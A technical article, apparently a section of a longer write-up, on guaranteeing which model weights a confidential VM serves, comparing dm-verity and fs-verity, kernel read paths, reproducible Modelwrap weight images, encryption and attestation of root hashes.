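| Sharing between versions | Each version normally needs a complete image | Versions can link to the same file | Versions use the same file in the store |
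| Value to attest | One root hash, with the volume's size and tree parameters | One digest per file, or the hash of a manifest | The digest of the metadata image |

fs-verity's main advantage is sharing. If a publisher corrects the chat template of a 500 GB model, a second composefs image of the model needs only the new template file and a small amount of metadata, and both versions use the same shards. The same goes for adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a base model. A full fine-tune gains nothing, because training changes almost every tensor and therefore every shard.

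dm-verity has an advantage against a malicious host that the table leaves out. With fs-verity, even under composefs, the files are on a writable file system whose own structures nobody has verified, such as the records of which disk blocks belong to which file. The host can't use these to change the weights. If it redirects part of a shard to other blocks, the hashes don't match. It could also mark part of the shard as a hole, a region that the file system fills with zeros without reading the disk, but fs-verity checks holes as well. The kernel still has to interpret the structures, though, and a malformed one might trigger a bug in the file-system code inside the CVM. Under dm-verity, that code receives only blocks that have already passed the check.

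For a machine that serves one fixed model, dm-verity is the simpler choice. Its root hash covers the file names and the set of files without a manifest or a second file system, and Tinfoil's deployment uses it. The examples in Debian's copy of the fs-verity documentation are Android application packages and executables managed by a package manager, so an operator who wanted to use fs-verity for weights would have to adapt a mechanism its developers designed for other kinds of files.

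## What happens when an inference server reads or memory-maps verified weights

An inference server can read weights from disk with `read()`, which copies part of a file into the server's own memory, or memory-map the file with `mmap()`, which makes it appear as a range of memory addresses. Tinfoil describes the inference server vLLM as calling `read()`, but libraries that load safetensors files commonly map them. The kernel checks the data either way, but it reports a failed check to the server differently and can do so at a different time.

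### An ordinary read

Suppose one tensor in the Gemma volume starts at data block 9,000,000 and takes up 64 MiB, or 16,384 blocks. The machine has just started, and none of the tensor is in memory.

1. The server calls `read()` and gives the kernel the address of a buffer. The kernel looks for the data in the page cache and doesn't find it.
2. The kernel sets aside empty pages in the cache, locks them and asks the file system to fill them. EROFS works out which blocks it needs and requests them from the dm-verity device.
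3. dm-verity passes the request to the disk. On most CVMs the host's virtual disk can't write to protected memory, so it puts the data in a buffer that the host and the CVM share. The CVM's kernel copies the data from there into the locked pages.
4. dm-verity hashes the contents of the pages and checks them against the tree.
5. If they match, the kernel marks the pages as up to date, unlocks them and copies their contents into the server's buffer.

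The host can still write to the shared buffer after step 3, but this no longer has any effect, because dm-verity hashes the protected copy and the server receives that same copy. If the kernel hashed the shared buffer before copying it, the host could change the data in between.

If a block doesn't match, the kernel never marks its page as up to date, and `read()` returns an input/output error. When the bad block is in the middle of a large request, the call may return the good data preceding that block, and the server gets the error on its next call. In Python, the error normally raises an exception that the program can catch and report.

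### A memory-mapped read

When the server maps a shard, the kernel only records which addresses belong to which part of the file. Mapping a 5 GB shard therefore succeeds at once, even if every block in it is corrupt. The kernel starts reading the data when the server accesses an address inside a tensor.

1. The processor finds no page of memory behind the address and raises a page fault, which pauses the server's thread and starts the kernel's fault handler.
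2. The kernel looks in the page cache. If the page is missing, the kernel requests it from the file system, usually along with some of its neighbours. This is called readahead.
3. The data goes through the same copying and checking as in an ordinary read.
4. The kernel connects the verified page to the address, and the thread repeats the instruction that caused the fault.

When the server memory-maps the weights, it works directly on the page in the cache, without a second copy. If the check fails, the kernel can't return an error code, because the server was executing an ordinary memory instruction, not a system call. Instead, the kernel sends a SIGBUS signal, which kills the process unless the program has a handler for it. The operator sees a crashed server and has to look in the kernel log to find out that a block was corrupt.

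A bad block that arrives through readahead doesn't cause a signal. The kernel leaves the page unusable and tries to read it again only if the server accesses it. A server that copies every tensor to a graphics processor before accepting requests will therefore find the corruption during startup. But llama.cpp can run a model on the CPU directly from mapped memory. If the model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, a prompt might access a corrupt page for the first time hours after startup and crash the server. An operator can avoid this delayed crash by reading every file once at startup, as long as the kernel still checks later reads.

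fs-verity produces the same errors, although the check runs in the file system and not in a device below it. Debian's copy of the documentation explains why each file system needed changes to support this. Adding a check to the function that handles `read()` would have missed memory maps, which don't use that function. The developers instead put the check at the point where data enters the page cache, since both routes go through it.

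### Cached pages and eviction

Later reads and mappings of the same data use the cached page without checking it again. If eight worker processes, one per GPU, map the same shard, each page may need to be read from disk and checked only once.

The kernel may evict cached pages when it needs memory. Since nothing has modified the weights, it discards the pages without writing them out, and if the server has mapped them, it also unmaps them from the server's address space. The next access reads the data from disk again, and the kernel rechecks it. But if the server has copied the weights into its own buffer, the kernel might write that copy to a swap disk that dm-verity doesn't cover.

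Caching can make dm-verity look broken in a test. Bhat (2013) described two experiments to the device-mapper mailing list in *dm-verity: Verification fails but do not see Input/Output Error on read*. In the first, Bhat set up a dm-verity device, overwrote data on the disk underneath and read it back through dm-verity, which produced no error. In the second, Bhat removed the dm-verity device before changing the data and then set it up again, and the read failed.

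The missing error in the first experiment doesn't show that dm-verity passed on altered data. The kernel may have served the read from a page it had cached earlier, or the change may still have been in the kernel's cache for the underlying disk, not yet written out. Patocka had already advised Bhat to bypass the cache with direct I/O or to unmount the file system first, because a mounted file system keeps some of its buffers even when the user asks the kernel to drop its caches. The same advice applies to testing a weight volume.

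### Direct I/O

A program can open a file with `O_DIRECT` to request that the kernel read data straight into the program's buffer, bypassing the page cache. This can save memory and copying when a loader reads each shard only once.

dm-verity still checks these reads, because it sits below the page cache. Since nothing stays in the cache, reading the same data twice means checking it twice. The program must align its requests to the disk's physical blocks, usually 4 KB, or the call fails with an "invalid argument" error that has nothing to do with verification.

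Direct I/O could make dm-verity report an error when the disk was intact. In an ordinary read, dm-verity hashes locked pages that no program can access. In a direct read, it hashes the program's own buffer, whose contents can change during the check. Patocka gives the example of a program that reads several blocks into the same buffer. If block 6 overwrites block 5 before dm-verity has hashed block 5, the hash doesn't match and dm-verity reports an error.

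His Linux kernel patch makes dm-verity read the block a second time after a mismatch, into a page of kernel memory that the program can't modify, and hash it there. If the hash is right, dm-verity copies the block into the program's buffer. Otherwise, the read fails as before. Torvalds merged the change for Linux 6.8, along with similar fixes for two other device-mapper targets.

The fix prevents false alarms and makes little difference to what a hostile host can do. The host can return different bytes for the second read, but dm-verity accepts them only if they have the right hash.

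fs-verity doesn't support direct I/O, because a read that bypassed the page cache would also bypass the check. If a program opens a verity file with `O_DIRECT`, the kernel silently falls back to an ordinary cached read. The program gets verified data but none of the savings it asked for. fs-verity also rules out DAX, a way of mapping certain storage devices directly into a program's memory, for the same reason.

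### Transfers from storage to the graphics processor

Weights usually pass through the CPU's memory before reaching a graphics processor (GPU). In code samples from NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*, a program reads a file into an ordinary buffer and then copies the buffer to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage can bypass CPU memory by letting a drive or network card write directly to GPU memory. AMD offers a similar library called hipFile.

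Neither library can use its direct path if the CPU has to check the data. NVIDIA's *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide* states that the file system must never need to access the data in CPU memory, and it lists checking checksums on reads as an operation that requires such access. The guide doesn't mention dm-verity or fs-verity, but both compute their hashes on the CPU, so the same restriction should apply to them.

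According to AMD's *Limitations* page for hipFile, hipFile falls back to a slower mode if any block layer other than LVM, Linux's volume manager, sits between the file system and a local NVMe drive. The page gives dm-crypt as an example, and dm-verity sits in the same position. Another version of AMD's page excludes the device mapper entirely. fs-verity adds no block layer, but it doesn't support the direct I/O that the fast path needs.

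Programs written for these libraries can still load verified weights through a compatibility mode, which copies the data through CPU memory. NVIDIA expects this mode to generally be at least as fast as ordinary file reads. The operator has to leave it available, because calls that can't use the direct path fail without it.

On a CVM, the direct path may not be available anyway. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets other devices access GPU memory directly, as incompatible with its confidential-computing modes. GPUDirect Storage needs GPUDirect RDMA for files on network storage. NVIDIA doesn't mention GPUDirect Storage with local drives in the notes, but it describes transfers between the CVM and the GPU as going through an encrypted staging buffer. An operator who already has to load weights through that buffer doesn't lose a direct path by adding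 dm-verity.

The GPU could in principle do the hashing. NVIDIA's requirements allow processing on the GPU, and the company suggests that software between the application and the file system could compute checksums there. A loader could transfer a shard directly, hash it in GPU memory and refuse to use it if the hash was wrong. Neither dm-verity nor fs-verity provides this, so it would be a separate verification system.

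### Checking the files once before loading

If a program hashes the weight files or checks their signatures only once, at startup, a hostile host can still return altered bytes when the server reads the files again. Whether this attack works depends partly on the page cache. If the CVM has plenty of memory, all 62.6 GB of the Gemma image might still be in the cache when the server loads it, and the server would get the bytes that the program checked. With the 554 GB model from Tinfoil's benchmarks, the kernel will often have evicted the early shards by the time the program reaches the last one. The host supplies the disk, so it can see when the CVM reads a block again. The kernel may evict a page from the cache at any time, so a one-time check gives no guarantee even on a machine with enough memory.

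A one-time check is safe if the CVM copies the files into protected memory, hashes the copies and loads the model only from them. For the largest model, the copies take up 554 GB of the CVM's memory until the server finishes loading, and the CVM must not swap any of this to an unprotected disk. The server also can't start loading until the CVM has copied and hashed every file. At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing 554 GB on one core would take more than four and a half minutes, though hashing several shards in parallel would shorten this.

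A modified loader could avoid most of this overhead by reading one shard into memory, hashing it, sending its tensors to the GPU, and reusing the memory for the next shard. It would need only enough extra memory for the largest shard.

| Method | Extra protected memory | When loading can start | Loader | Safe if the host changes the disk later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash the files, then read them again | Very little | After hashing all files | Unmodified | No |
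| Copy all files into memory and hash the copies | The whole checkpoint | After copying and hashing all files | Unmodified | Yes |
| Read, hash and load one shard at a time | One shard | After the first shard | Modified | Yes |
| dm-verity | Cached pages that the kernel can discard | After the first blocks | Unmodified | Yes |

dm-verity's advantage here is smaller than it was on phones. Debian's documentation justifies fs-verity with the example of Android application packages, which contain translations and other resources that a given phone may never use. Hashing a whole package before starting the application would waste time. A server normally needs all of its model's weights, so it has to hash nearly everything in any case. The same documentation concedes that if a machine must hash a whole file in advance, an ordinary SHA-256 hash is simpler than a tree and a bit faster.

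The main advantages of dm-verity for weights are that it works with an unmodified loader and doesn't need to keep a complete copy in memory. It is also the better choice for a server that leaves its weights in mapped files, because the server may read from disk again at any time, and a hash computed at startup can't protect those later reads.

### What dm-verity does after a mismatch

When a data block has the wrong hash, dm-verity first reads it again, as Patocka's fix requires. If the operator has set up forward error correction (FEC), dm-verity then tries to repair the block. If the block still fails verification, the response depends on a setting, for which the Linux kernel documentation lists three alternatives to the default.

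| Setting | Response | What a hostile host can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | The read fails | Stop the server from loading some or all of the model |
| `restart_on_corruption` | The machine restarts | Force repeated restarts |
| `panic_on_corruption` | The kernel panics | Stop the machine |
| `ignore_corruption` | The kernel logs the problem and delivers the data | Change the weights |

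The default, restart and panic settings affect only availability, which the host controls anyway because it can switch the machine off. Restarting or panicking can still be useful if the loader handles errors badly. For example, a loader might treat an unreadable chat template as missing and use a built-in one instead. The host could then force that substitution by corrupting the template's blocks. Restarting or panicking at the first corrupt block prevents this. With `restart_on_corruption`, some program on the machine must also detect repeated failures, or the machine may restart forever.

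`ignore_corruption` is useful for diagnosing a faulty disk, but it removes dm-verity's protection against a hostile host. In this mode, the error handler in the Linux kernel's *dm verity target* source code reports success, so the altered block still reaches the server. dm-verity also changes its status from V (valid) to C (corruption), but this has no effect unless a program inside the machine checks it. The boot measurements stay the same, so a remote user can't detect the corruption from them.

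FEC stores extra Reed–Solomon data from which dm-verity can reconstruct damaged blocks. Two bytes of correction data for every 253 bytes of data add about 0.8% to storage, roughly as much as the hash tree. dm-verity hashes a repaired block before accepting it, so a host that tampers with the correction data can make a repair fail but can't insert different weights. FEC is most useful on a device that has no other copy of its data, whereas a weight server can usually download the image again.

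`ignore_zero_blocks` is also safe, despite its name. With this option, dm-verity returns zeros without checking the disk when the hash tree shows that a block should contain only zeros. The host can't choose which blocks these are without changing the tree.

fs-verity has none of these settings. It doesn't repair data, and a mismatch always ends in an input/output error or a SIGBUS signal.

### Why checking a block only once is not enough

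With `check_at_most_once`, dm-verity records which data blocks have passed and doesn't check them again. The record takes one bit per block, or about 1.9 MB for the Gemma volume. The developers added the option for devices with slow processors or little memory. dm-verity still checks hash blocks whenever it reads them from disk, but this doesn't protect data blocks it no longer checks.

The option still detects changes that somebody made while the machine was off, because the first read after startup finds them. It doesn't detect changes made while the machine is running. The attack on a weight server is straightforward:

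1. The server loads the model, and the host returns the genuine blocks. dm-verity marks each one as checked.
2. The kernel evicts some of the pages to free memory.
3. The server needs the data again, perhaps because it has crashed and restarted inside the same CVM, or because another worker process is loading the same shard.
4. The host recognises the repeated request and returns altered blocks. dm-verity passes them on without hashing them.

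The option has the same weakness as hashing the files once at startup, except that the kernel does the checking, once for each block. A server that read every block exactly once and kept the weights in GPU memory would avoid this weakness, but an operator can't easily guarantee that every worker process and every restart will behave this way. Such a server would also gain almost nothing from the option, since it never repeats a read.

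dm-verity takes `check_at_most_once` and `ignore_corruption` as optional arguments in the same parameter list as the root hash. Measured code has to set the whole list, because a host that could add either argument could get dm-verity to return altered weights without changing the root hash.

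## Building a weight image whose root hash others can reproduce

dm-verity enforces the root hash of a quantized copy as strictly as that of the published weights. To find out which of them a root hash belongs to, an outsider can pack the published checkpoint and compare the result. This works only if everyone who packs the same checkpoint gets the same volume, byte for byte.

Software in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) has the same problem. If the expected measurements come only from the CVM's operator, the user can't learn from a match what the software does. The FOSDEM 2024 talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* is subtitled "Why remote attestation is worthless without it". "Worthless" is a little strong for weights, because even a root hash that nobody can interpret shows whether the model has changed.

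### Why the same files give different root hashes

dm-verity hashes a volume, not a set of files. Somebody first has to build a file system around the files, and the builder's choices end up in the volume too.

| Source of difference | What two builders might do differently | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File order | Write the shards in whatever order the source directory lists them | Shards are at different positions in the volume |
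| Timestamps | Download the files on different days | Blocks of file-system metadata differ |
| File-system identifier | Let the tool choose a random one | The block with the file system's own header differs |
| Block alignment | Start a shard at the beginning of a block or partway through | Almost every block of the shard differs |
| Tool version | Use releases that arrange files or metadata differently | Anything from one block to the whole layout differs |
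| Salt | Let the tool choose a random one | Every hash differs, even if the data is identical |

Suppose two builders pack the same 5 GB shard, but one image has an extra block in front of it. The shard's 1.2 million blocks keep their hashes, but each hash moves one entry along in the tree, so all the hash blocks above them change. If the extra data is 100 bytes instead of a whole block, the data blocks change as well. In both cases the root hashes differ, and comparing them can't show whether the volumes differ in one timestamp or in all their weights.

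Other projects that need reproducible images fix the same details. A Go package for building EROFS images, documented on pkg.go.dev, gives the files a set timestamp, clears the file system's identifier and passes explicit block sizes and a salt to `veritysetup`. The packer in pkg.go.dev's *pack* (2026) packs models in a different format, without a disk image, but takes similar precautions. It always puts weights first, then configuration files, then documentation. It sorts each group by path and leaves timestamps out of the metadata.

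### How Modelwrap packs a checkpoint

For a public model, Modelwrap goes from a name on Hugging Face to a finished volume in six steps.

1. The user names a model and a revision, for example `google/gemma-4-31B-it` at the commit beginning 419b2efe. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, so a commit hash always refers to the same files. The default branch doesn't, because it moves whenever the publisher uploads something.
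2. Modelwrap downloads the files and checks them against Hugging Face's checksums. This catches a damaged download, but the checksums come from the same site as the files, so it gives no protection if the site itself is dishonest.
3. It normalises the directory structure. A download directory can contain links and bookkeeping files that have nothing to do with the model.
4. It builds an EROFS image of the directory.
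5. It runs `veritysetup` to build the hash tree. Modelwrap specifies the format, algorithm and block sizes explicitly, so the tree stays the same if a later version of `veritysetup` has different defaults. It also supplies the salt, which `veritysetup` would otherwise choose at random.
6. It writes the image and the tree to one file, with the extension `.mpk`, and a short reference string to another, with the extension `.info`.

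Modelwrap computes the volume's identifier from the model's name and revision. This identifier doesn't affect the root hash, because it is in the dm-verity header, outside both the data and the tree. The EROFS file system has its own identifier inside the data, and it must also be the same in every build.

The salt comes from the name and revision too, so if a publisher corrects a typo in the model's description, the commit hash changes, and with it the salt and every hash in the tree. The same files in a repository with another name also get a different root hash. Volumes with equal root hashes are therefore identical, but volumes with different root hashes may still hold the same weights.

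The remaining source of variation is the software. The `modelwrap` command is a launcher that runs the packer inside a container image, a packaged set of programs and libraries. Each release of the launcher contains the hash of the matching container image, so two people using the same release also use the same tools. According to Tinfoil, the container installs its Debian packages from a dated snapshot of Debian's archive, at fixed versions: erofs-utils 1.8.6, cryptsetup 2.7.5 (which includes `veritysetup`) and gdisk 1.0.10. Separate lists of hashes fix the Python packages and the libraries that go into the packer. A user can skip the container with `--local`, but then the output depends on the versions installed on the machine.

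The EROFS builder needs pinning more than the other tools do. Once the data and parameters are fixed, every correct dm-verity program produces the same tree. EROFS, however, allows more than one valid image of the same files. For example, the builder can store the end of a file next to the file's metadata or in a separate block.

### Pack schemas

If Tinfoil upgrades its pinned EROFS tool, the new version might arrange the same files differently, and people running the updated packer could then no longer reproduce old root hashes.

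Tinfoil makes root hashes reproducible with numbered pack schemas. Each schema is a frozen specification of the file layout and file-system tools, and all schemas use the same dm-verity parameters, so a model's pinned revision and schema number determine its root hash. The official registry of schemas is `SPEC.md` in Modelwrap's repository.

Packing the same revision under schemas 1 and 2 produces two images with different root hashes, although an inference server would read identical files from either. No one can tell from the hashes alone that the images hold the same weights. To confirm it, someone has to pack the revision both ways, or mount both images and compare the files.

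An operator records the schema in an optional field of the machine's configuration, which defaults to schema 1. The CVM doesn't need this field to check the weights, so the model still loads if the number is wrong, but an outsider who follows the recipe gets a root hash that doesn't match.

The documentation for Modelwrap 0.2.1, from July 2026, doesn't list a schema option, so Tinfoil's rebuild command, which starts with `modelwrap --schema 2`, presumably needs a later release. Tinfoil also gives the same reference string for Gemma 4 31B in two sample configurations, one with `schema: 2` and one without. Since the schemas arrange the bytes differently, at most one of these samples should be reproducible. The string is therefore safer to use as an example of the format than as a test of one's own build.

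### The reference string

The reference string joins three values with underscores.

| Part | Value in the Gemma example | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root hash | 0900ca6b…7e1276ab | The 32-byte value that dm-verity enforces, in 64 hexadecimal digits |
| Hash offset | 62578683904 | The size of the data in bytes, which also determines where the tree starts |
| Identifier | 59fe9787-ed93-577a-9fd9-a7804c932a11 | A label for the volume |

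The identifier is a version 5 UUID, a kind that software computes by hashing a name (the first digit of the third group gives the version). A host can write any identifier onto a disk, so the identifier isn't a security check. If the host attaches the wrong volume under the right label, checking the volume against the root hash reveals the mismatch.

The string doesn't include the salt, so anyone checking a volume also needs the model's name and revision, which are in a separate field of the configuration.

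### Opening the volume without its header

To open a dm-verity volume, a user normally gives `veritysetup` the root hash, and it reads the other parameters from the header on the disk. This is convenient when the computer's owner built the disk, but on a CVM the host can write anything in the header.

A false data size is the most obvious danger, because a root hash identifies the data only in combination with its size. If the header could name a weak hash function with a 32-byte output, the host would only have to find a block that this function maps to the attested root hash. A malformed header might also trigger a bug in `veritysetup` before dm-verity checks anything.

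Modelwrap avoids all three by opening the volume with `--no-superblock` (the superblock is the header), so the machine has to supply every parameter itself.

| Parameter | Where the CVM gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Root hash | The reference string |
| Number of data blocks | The hash offset divided by 4,096 |
| Start of the tree | The hash offset plus 4,096 bytes |
| Salt | SHA-256 of the model's name and revision |
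| Format, algorithm and block sizes | Constants in the software |

The hardware's measurements cover the configuration and the software, so the host can't change any of these values without changing the attestation report. Opening volumes this way seems fairly new. Modelwrap 0.2.1 added functions for deriving the salt and the other parameters, and those functions aren't in Tinfoil's published interface for version 0.2.0, which is about five weeks older.

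Other systems rely on the header, including Ubuntu's snapd, a package manager that also has code for starting CVMs. According to a comment in Debian's *cmd_initramfs_mounts_cvm.go*, snapd's CVM mode gives `veritysetup` a root hash and no other options. A host still can't substitute files of its choice, because most false parameters make verification fail. But relying on the header gives a security reviewer more to examine, which Modelwrap avoids with one option and some arithmetic.

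### Checking a public model

Suppose a user wants to know whether a service that claims to run Gemma 4 31B really does. Tinfoil keeps the configuration of each deployment in a public repository, and the user's software can check that the CVM started with that configuration. The user still has to find out which weights the root hash in the configuration stands for.

1. The user copies the model's name, revision, reference string and schema number from the configuration.
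2. They check on Hugging Face that the repository belongs to Google and contains that commit. A repository with a similar name could belong to anyone.
3. They run Modelwrap with the same name, revision and schema. This needs Docker and about 126 GB of disk space for the download and the finished image, but no graphics processor. If the publisher restricts downloads, it also needs a Hugging Face access token.
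4. They compare the string in the new `.info` file with the one in the configuration. The hash offset has to match as well as the root hash.

The rebuild is essential because the CVM never checks the model's name against Hugging Face. A dishonest operator could pack a quantized copy, compute the salt from Google's name and revision, and put the root hash next to that name in the configuration. The machine would start normally and every read would pass verification. Others could detect the substitution only by packing the real revision and getting a different root hash.

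A public log of releases doesn't replace this step. Tinfoil concedes that, for its own software, the log records only which binary its build system produced, and that a reproducible build is needed to check that the binary matches the published source. For weights, a log keeps the operator from quietly withdrawing a claim later, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true.

The user in this example also relies on Tinfoil's packer. If the container altered a few tensors in every model it packed, every rebuild would match the deployed root hash, but the weights would be wrong. An auditor can rule this out by mounting the image and comparing each file's hash with the checksum on Hugging Face. They can also read the packer's open source code and build the packer themselves.

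If the strings don't match, the operator may still be honest. The auditor might have used the wrong schema or the `--local` option, or packed a mirror of the repository under another name. To find out, the auditor could get the deployed image from the operator, verify it against the attested root hash, mount it and compare the files directly. This would work even if the image weren't reproducible, but reproducible packing saves the operator from distributing hundreds of gigabytes to everyone who asks.

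Few users will download a model of this size to check a chat service, but one person can publish the result for a given configuration, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the work. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for Ethereum, plans for this with its own machine images. Its *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes a tiered system in which users choose how much to verify.

Users who can't rebuild the image might instead rely on hardware attestation of the build. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes compiling software inside a trusted execution environment, which then certifies that a particular binary came from a particular snapshot of the source code. An operator could run a weight packer the same way and publish a certificate linking the Hugging Face revision to the root hash. Users would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, but they already do if they accept the CVM's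 attestation report.

A rebuild also depends on files that other people host. If the publisher deletes the repository or the old container image disappears, nobody can repeat the check from scratch, so an auditor who expects a dispute should keep copies of the checkpoint and the packer.

### Checking a private model

Modelwrap can also pack a directory of weights that isn't on Hugging Face. There is no commit to use as the revision, so Modelwrap hashes the directory's contents instead. By default, the model's identity is the directory's name followed by this hash.

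The owner puts the root hash in the configuration as before, and users see it in the same place. They can record it and check later whether it has changed. If it hasn't, the CVM is set up to accept only the same weights, tokenizer and configuration files, so neither the owner nor the company that runs the machines can secretly replace the model with a cheaper one during a contract.

But users don't have the files to pack, so they can't tell what the root hash was computed from. The owner could describe the model as a full-precision fine-tune of a well-known base but serve a quantized version from the first day, and the root hash would stay the same. If the root hash does change, users have only the owner's word for whether the cause was new weights, a corrected chat template or a move to another pack schema.

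An auditor could close part of this gap. The owner would give the auditor the directory under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would test the model, pack it and publish the root hash with the results. Users could then confirm that their model was the one the auditor had tested, without seeing its weights. The same approach would let an owner who had kept the files show in a later dispute which model was in use on a given date.

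Some information about a private model becomes public anyway. Tinfoil requires customers to keep their configurations in public repositories, and the hash offset in the reference string reveals the size of the image. For Gemma, 62.6 billion bytes at two bytes per weight implies about 31 billion weights, which is correct. The machine also needs the model's identity to compute the salt, so a revealing directory name could end up in the public configuration. The owner can avoid that by giving Modelwrap a neutral name.

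### Encrypting the weights

Modelwrap has an encrypted format, EMWP, for owners who want to keep their weights secret from the host. The packer first builds the EROFS image and its hash tree as usual. It then encrypts the image, the header and the tree together and places the result in a single partition of a disk image.

When the inference server reads a shard, the data passes through the layers in the opposite order:

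1. The host's disk supplies encrypted blocks.
2. dm-crypt decrypts them inside the CVM.
3. dm-verity hashes the decrypted blocks and checks them against the tree, which dm-crypt has also decrypted.
4. EROFS turns the verified blocks into files.

dm-verity supplies all the integrity here. The encryption uses AES in XTS mode, a standard choice for disks, which keeps the encrypted data the same length as the original and so has no room for a checksum. If the host flips one bit on the disk, dm-crypt doesn't notice. It decrypts the surrounding 16 bytes to unpredictable values, and in a model with 16-bit weights that ruins eight of them. The host couldn't choose the new values, but without dm-verity it could damage any part of the model it wanted.

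When dm-verity sits above dm-crypt, it hashes the decrypted data, so the root hash doesn't depend on the encryption key. An auditor who has the weights can reproduce the root hash without the key, and the owner can change the key without changing the root hash. If dm-verity sat below and hashed the encrypted data, the same model would have a different root hash under each key.

Encrypting the tree along with the data matters for secrecy because an exposed tree would give the host a hash of every 4 KB block. The host could hash the blocks of well-known models with the same salt, look for matches, and perhaps learn which model the owner started from.

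#### One key per image

The owner holds a 64-byte master key, and Modelwrap derives a separate encryption key for each image. It uses HKDF, a standard method for deriving keys, which is built on HMAC, a hash function that takes a key. HKDF computes

P = HMAC(root hash and identifier, master key)

T₁ = HMAC(P, label ‖ 1)

T₂ = HMAC(P, T₁ ‖ label ‖ 2)

In each line, the first argument of HMAC is its key. The label is a fixed string that names the purpose and version of the derived key. T₁ and T₂ are 32 bytes each and together form the 64-byte dm-crypt key.

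The packer can derive the key only after it finishes the hash tree, because the root hash is one of the inputs. The CVM computes the same key from the master key and the attested reference string.

Using a different key for each image hides the similarities between images from the host. In XTS mode, the same 16 bytes at the same position on the disk always produce the same encrypted bytes under the same key. If an owner encrypted two versions of a model with one key, the host could compare the disks and see which parts had changed. Modelwrap also fixes the position of the encrypted partition, so an owner who repeats the whole process gets the same encrypted partition again.

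#### Delivering the master key

Encryption keeps the weights from the host only if the master key reaches the CVM without being exposed to the host. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, like Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, makes key release depend on attestation. If someone changes the boot chain or the inference server, the measurements change, and the owner has to approve the new measurements before the changed machine can get the keys.

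Tinfoil's *Private secrets* describes a version of this in which the customer runs the server that holds the key. On every boot, the CVM requests a single-use random number from the key server and returns an attestation that includes it, so an old attestation won't work. The key server checks the attestation against a policy naming an approved repository, release and internet domain. If the attestation matches, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM.

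The policy includes the domain because the configurations are public. Anyone can deploy the same release and get a genuine attestation with identical measurements, so a key server that checked only the measurements would release the key to a stranger's deployment. The stranger can't get a certificate for the customer's domain, so the key server refuses the connection.

Tinfoil still labels this feature as beta. Its standard method stores customers' secrets on its own infrastructure, where the company can read them, so a customer who delivered the master key that way would have to trust Tinfoil not to decrypt the weights. Even with the key, Tinfoil couldn't get the CVM to accept altered weights, which would decrypt correctly but fail dm-verity's check.

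## Tying the root hash to an attestation report

A user can rebuild a volume to find out which weights a root hash stands for. The user also needs evidence that a particular machine enforces that root hash, but an attestation report has no field for it. The report contains a few measurements and a short field that software in the CVM can fill in. Each measurement is a hash, so nobody can read a root hash out of it. The user's software must instead start with a known root hash, compute the measurement that a correctly configured machine would produce, and compare it with the one in the report.

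The calculation depends on the processor. AMD's SEV-SNP technology produces a single launch measurement. Intel's equivalent, TDX, has one register for the firmware, called MRTD, and four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which firmware and software extend as the machine starts and runs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give the rule for extending a register:

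new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ data)

Software can add an entry this way, but it can't remove one or set the register to a value of its choice. (dstack, which appears several times below, is Phala Network's open-source framework for running containers in CVMs.)

### Five places for the root hash

| Place | What a verifier recomputes | Code that has to enforce the root hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel command line | The boot measurement, from the firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk and exact command line | The kernel or initial RAM disk |
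| Configuration file | The file's hash, then the boot measurement with that hash on the command line | A boot program that checks the file and opens the volume |
| Verified root file system | The root hash of the operating-system image, then the boot measurement | A program in that image |
| Register extended after boot | The boot measurement, then the register's value from a log of events | The program that extends the register and opens the volume |
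| Container policy | The root hash of each image layer, the policy's hash and the boot measurement | The agent that starts containers |

The simplest place to put the root hash is the kernel command line. The Linux kernel documentation describes passing dm-verity's parameters this way, as long as something verifies the line. Without that check, a malicious hypervisor could change the line without touching the kernel, according to *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a help page from the hosting company Onidel. The launch measurement on an AMD machine also depends on the processor model and the number of virtual processors, so a verifier needs to know those too.

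Intel TDX systems don't all use the registers the same way. COCOON, a confidential inference network, measures the initial RAM disk into RTMR2 with the command line, as described in its documentation, *TDX and Guest Images*. dstack measures it into RTMR1 with the kernel, according to an audit by zkSecurity (2025). A verifier therefore needs a tool that matches the particular system, such as dstack's dstack-mr, which runs on computers without TDX.

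The verifier also has to compare the whole command line, because other text on it can weaken the check. For example, composefs can take an expected digest from the command line, and a question mark before the digest makes fs-verity optional.

A configuration file has room for much more, such as the containers to run and their options, and only its 32-byte hash goes on the command line. The drawback is that the user has to trust an extra program. This program must hash the file, stop if the hash is wrong, and take the root hash from the copy it checked. If it read the file from the host's disk a second time, the host could supply a different root hash.

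If dm-verity protects the root file system, which contains the operating system's programs and settings, any file in it can hold the root hash of a separate weight volume. The root file system's own hash goes on the command line or, in Wang and colleagues' design, into a single measured file that combines the kernel, initial RAM disk and boot parameters. To check the weights, a verifier has to rebuild the operating-system image, or trust whoever published its root hash, and then find the weight volume's hash in the image. Changing the model requires a new image.

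When a machine is told which model to load only after it boots, the root hash can go in RTMR3, a register that can be extended at runtime. Before opening the volume, a measured program extends RTMR3 with the root hash and logs the event. The log needs no separate protection because a verifier recalculates the register's value from it and checks that the result matches the value the processor signed. dstack extends RTMR3 with the hash of its compose file, which describes the application's containers, before the machine gets its keys.

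The register only keeps a record, so it doesn't stop a machine from loading the wrong model. The verifier has to notice the unexpected entry and reject the machine. It also has to know which program added each entry. Applications on dstack can add their own events, so a dishonest application could log the root hash of a model it never loaded. dstack adds a `boot-mr-done` event before any application starts, and a verifier can trust only the entries up to that event to have come from the measured setup code.

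Entries also accumulate, so after a machine switches models, its register has both root hashes. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with short-lived groups of containers. They freeze RTMR3 after setup and put a hash of each group's identity and specification in the report's 64-byte free field. The processor signs this field again for each request.

A container image is a stack of layers that each hold some of the files. In Parma, a design for confidential containers, an attested policy lists a dm-verity root hash for each layer, and an agent in the CVM mounts only the listed layers. Such a policy covers the weights if they are in one of the layers or if it also lists the weight volume.

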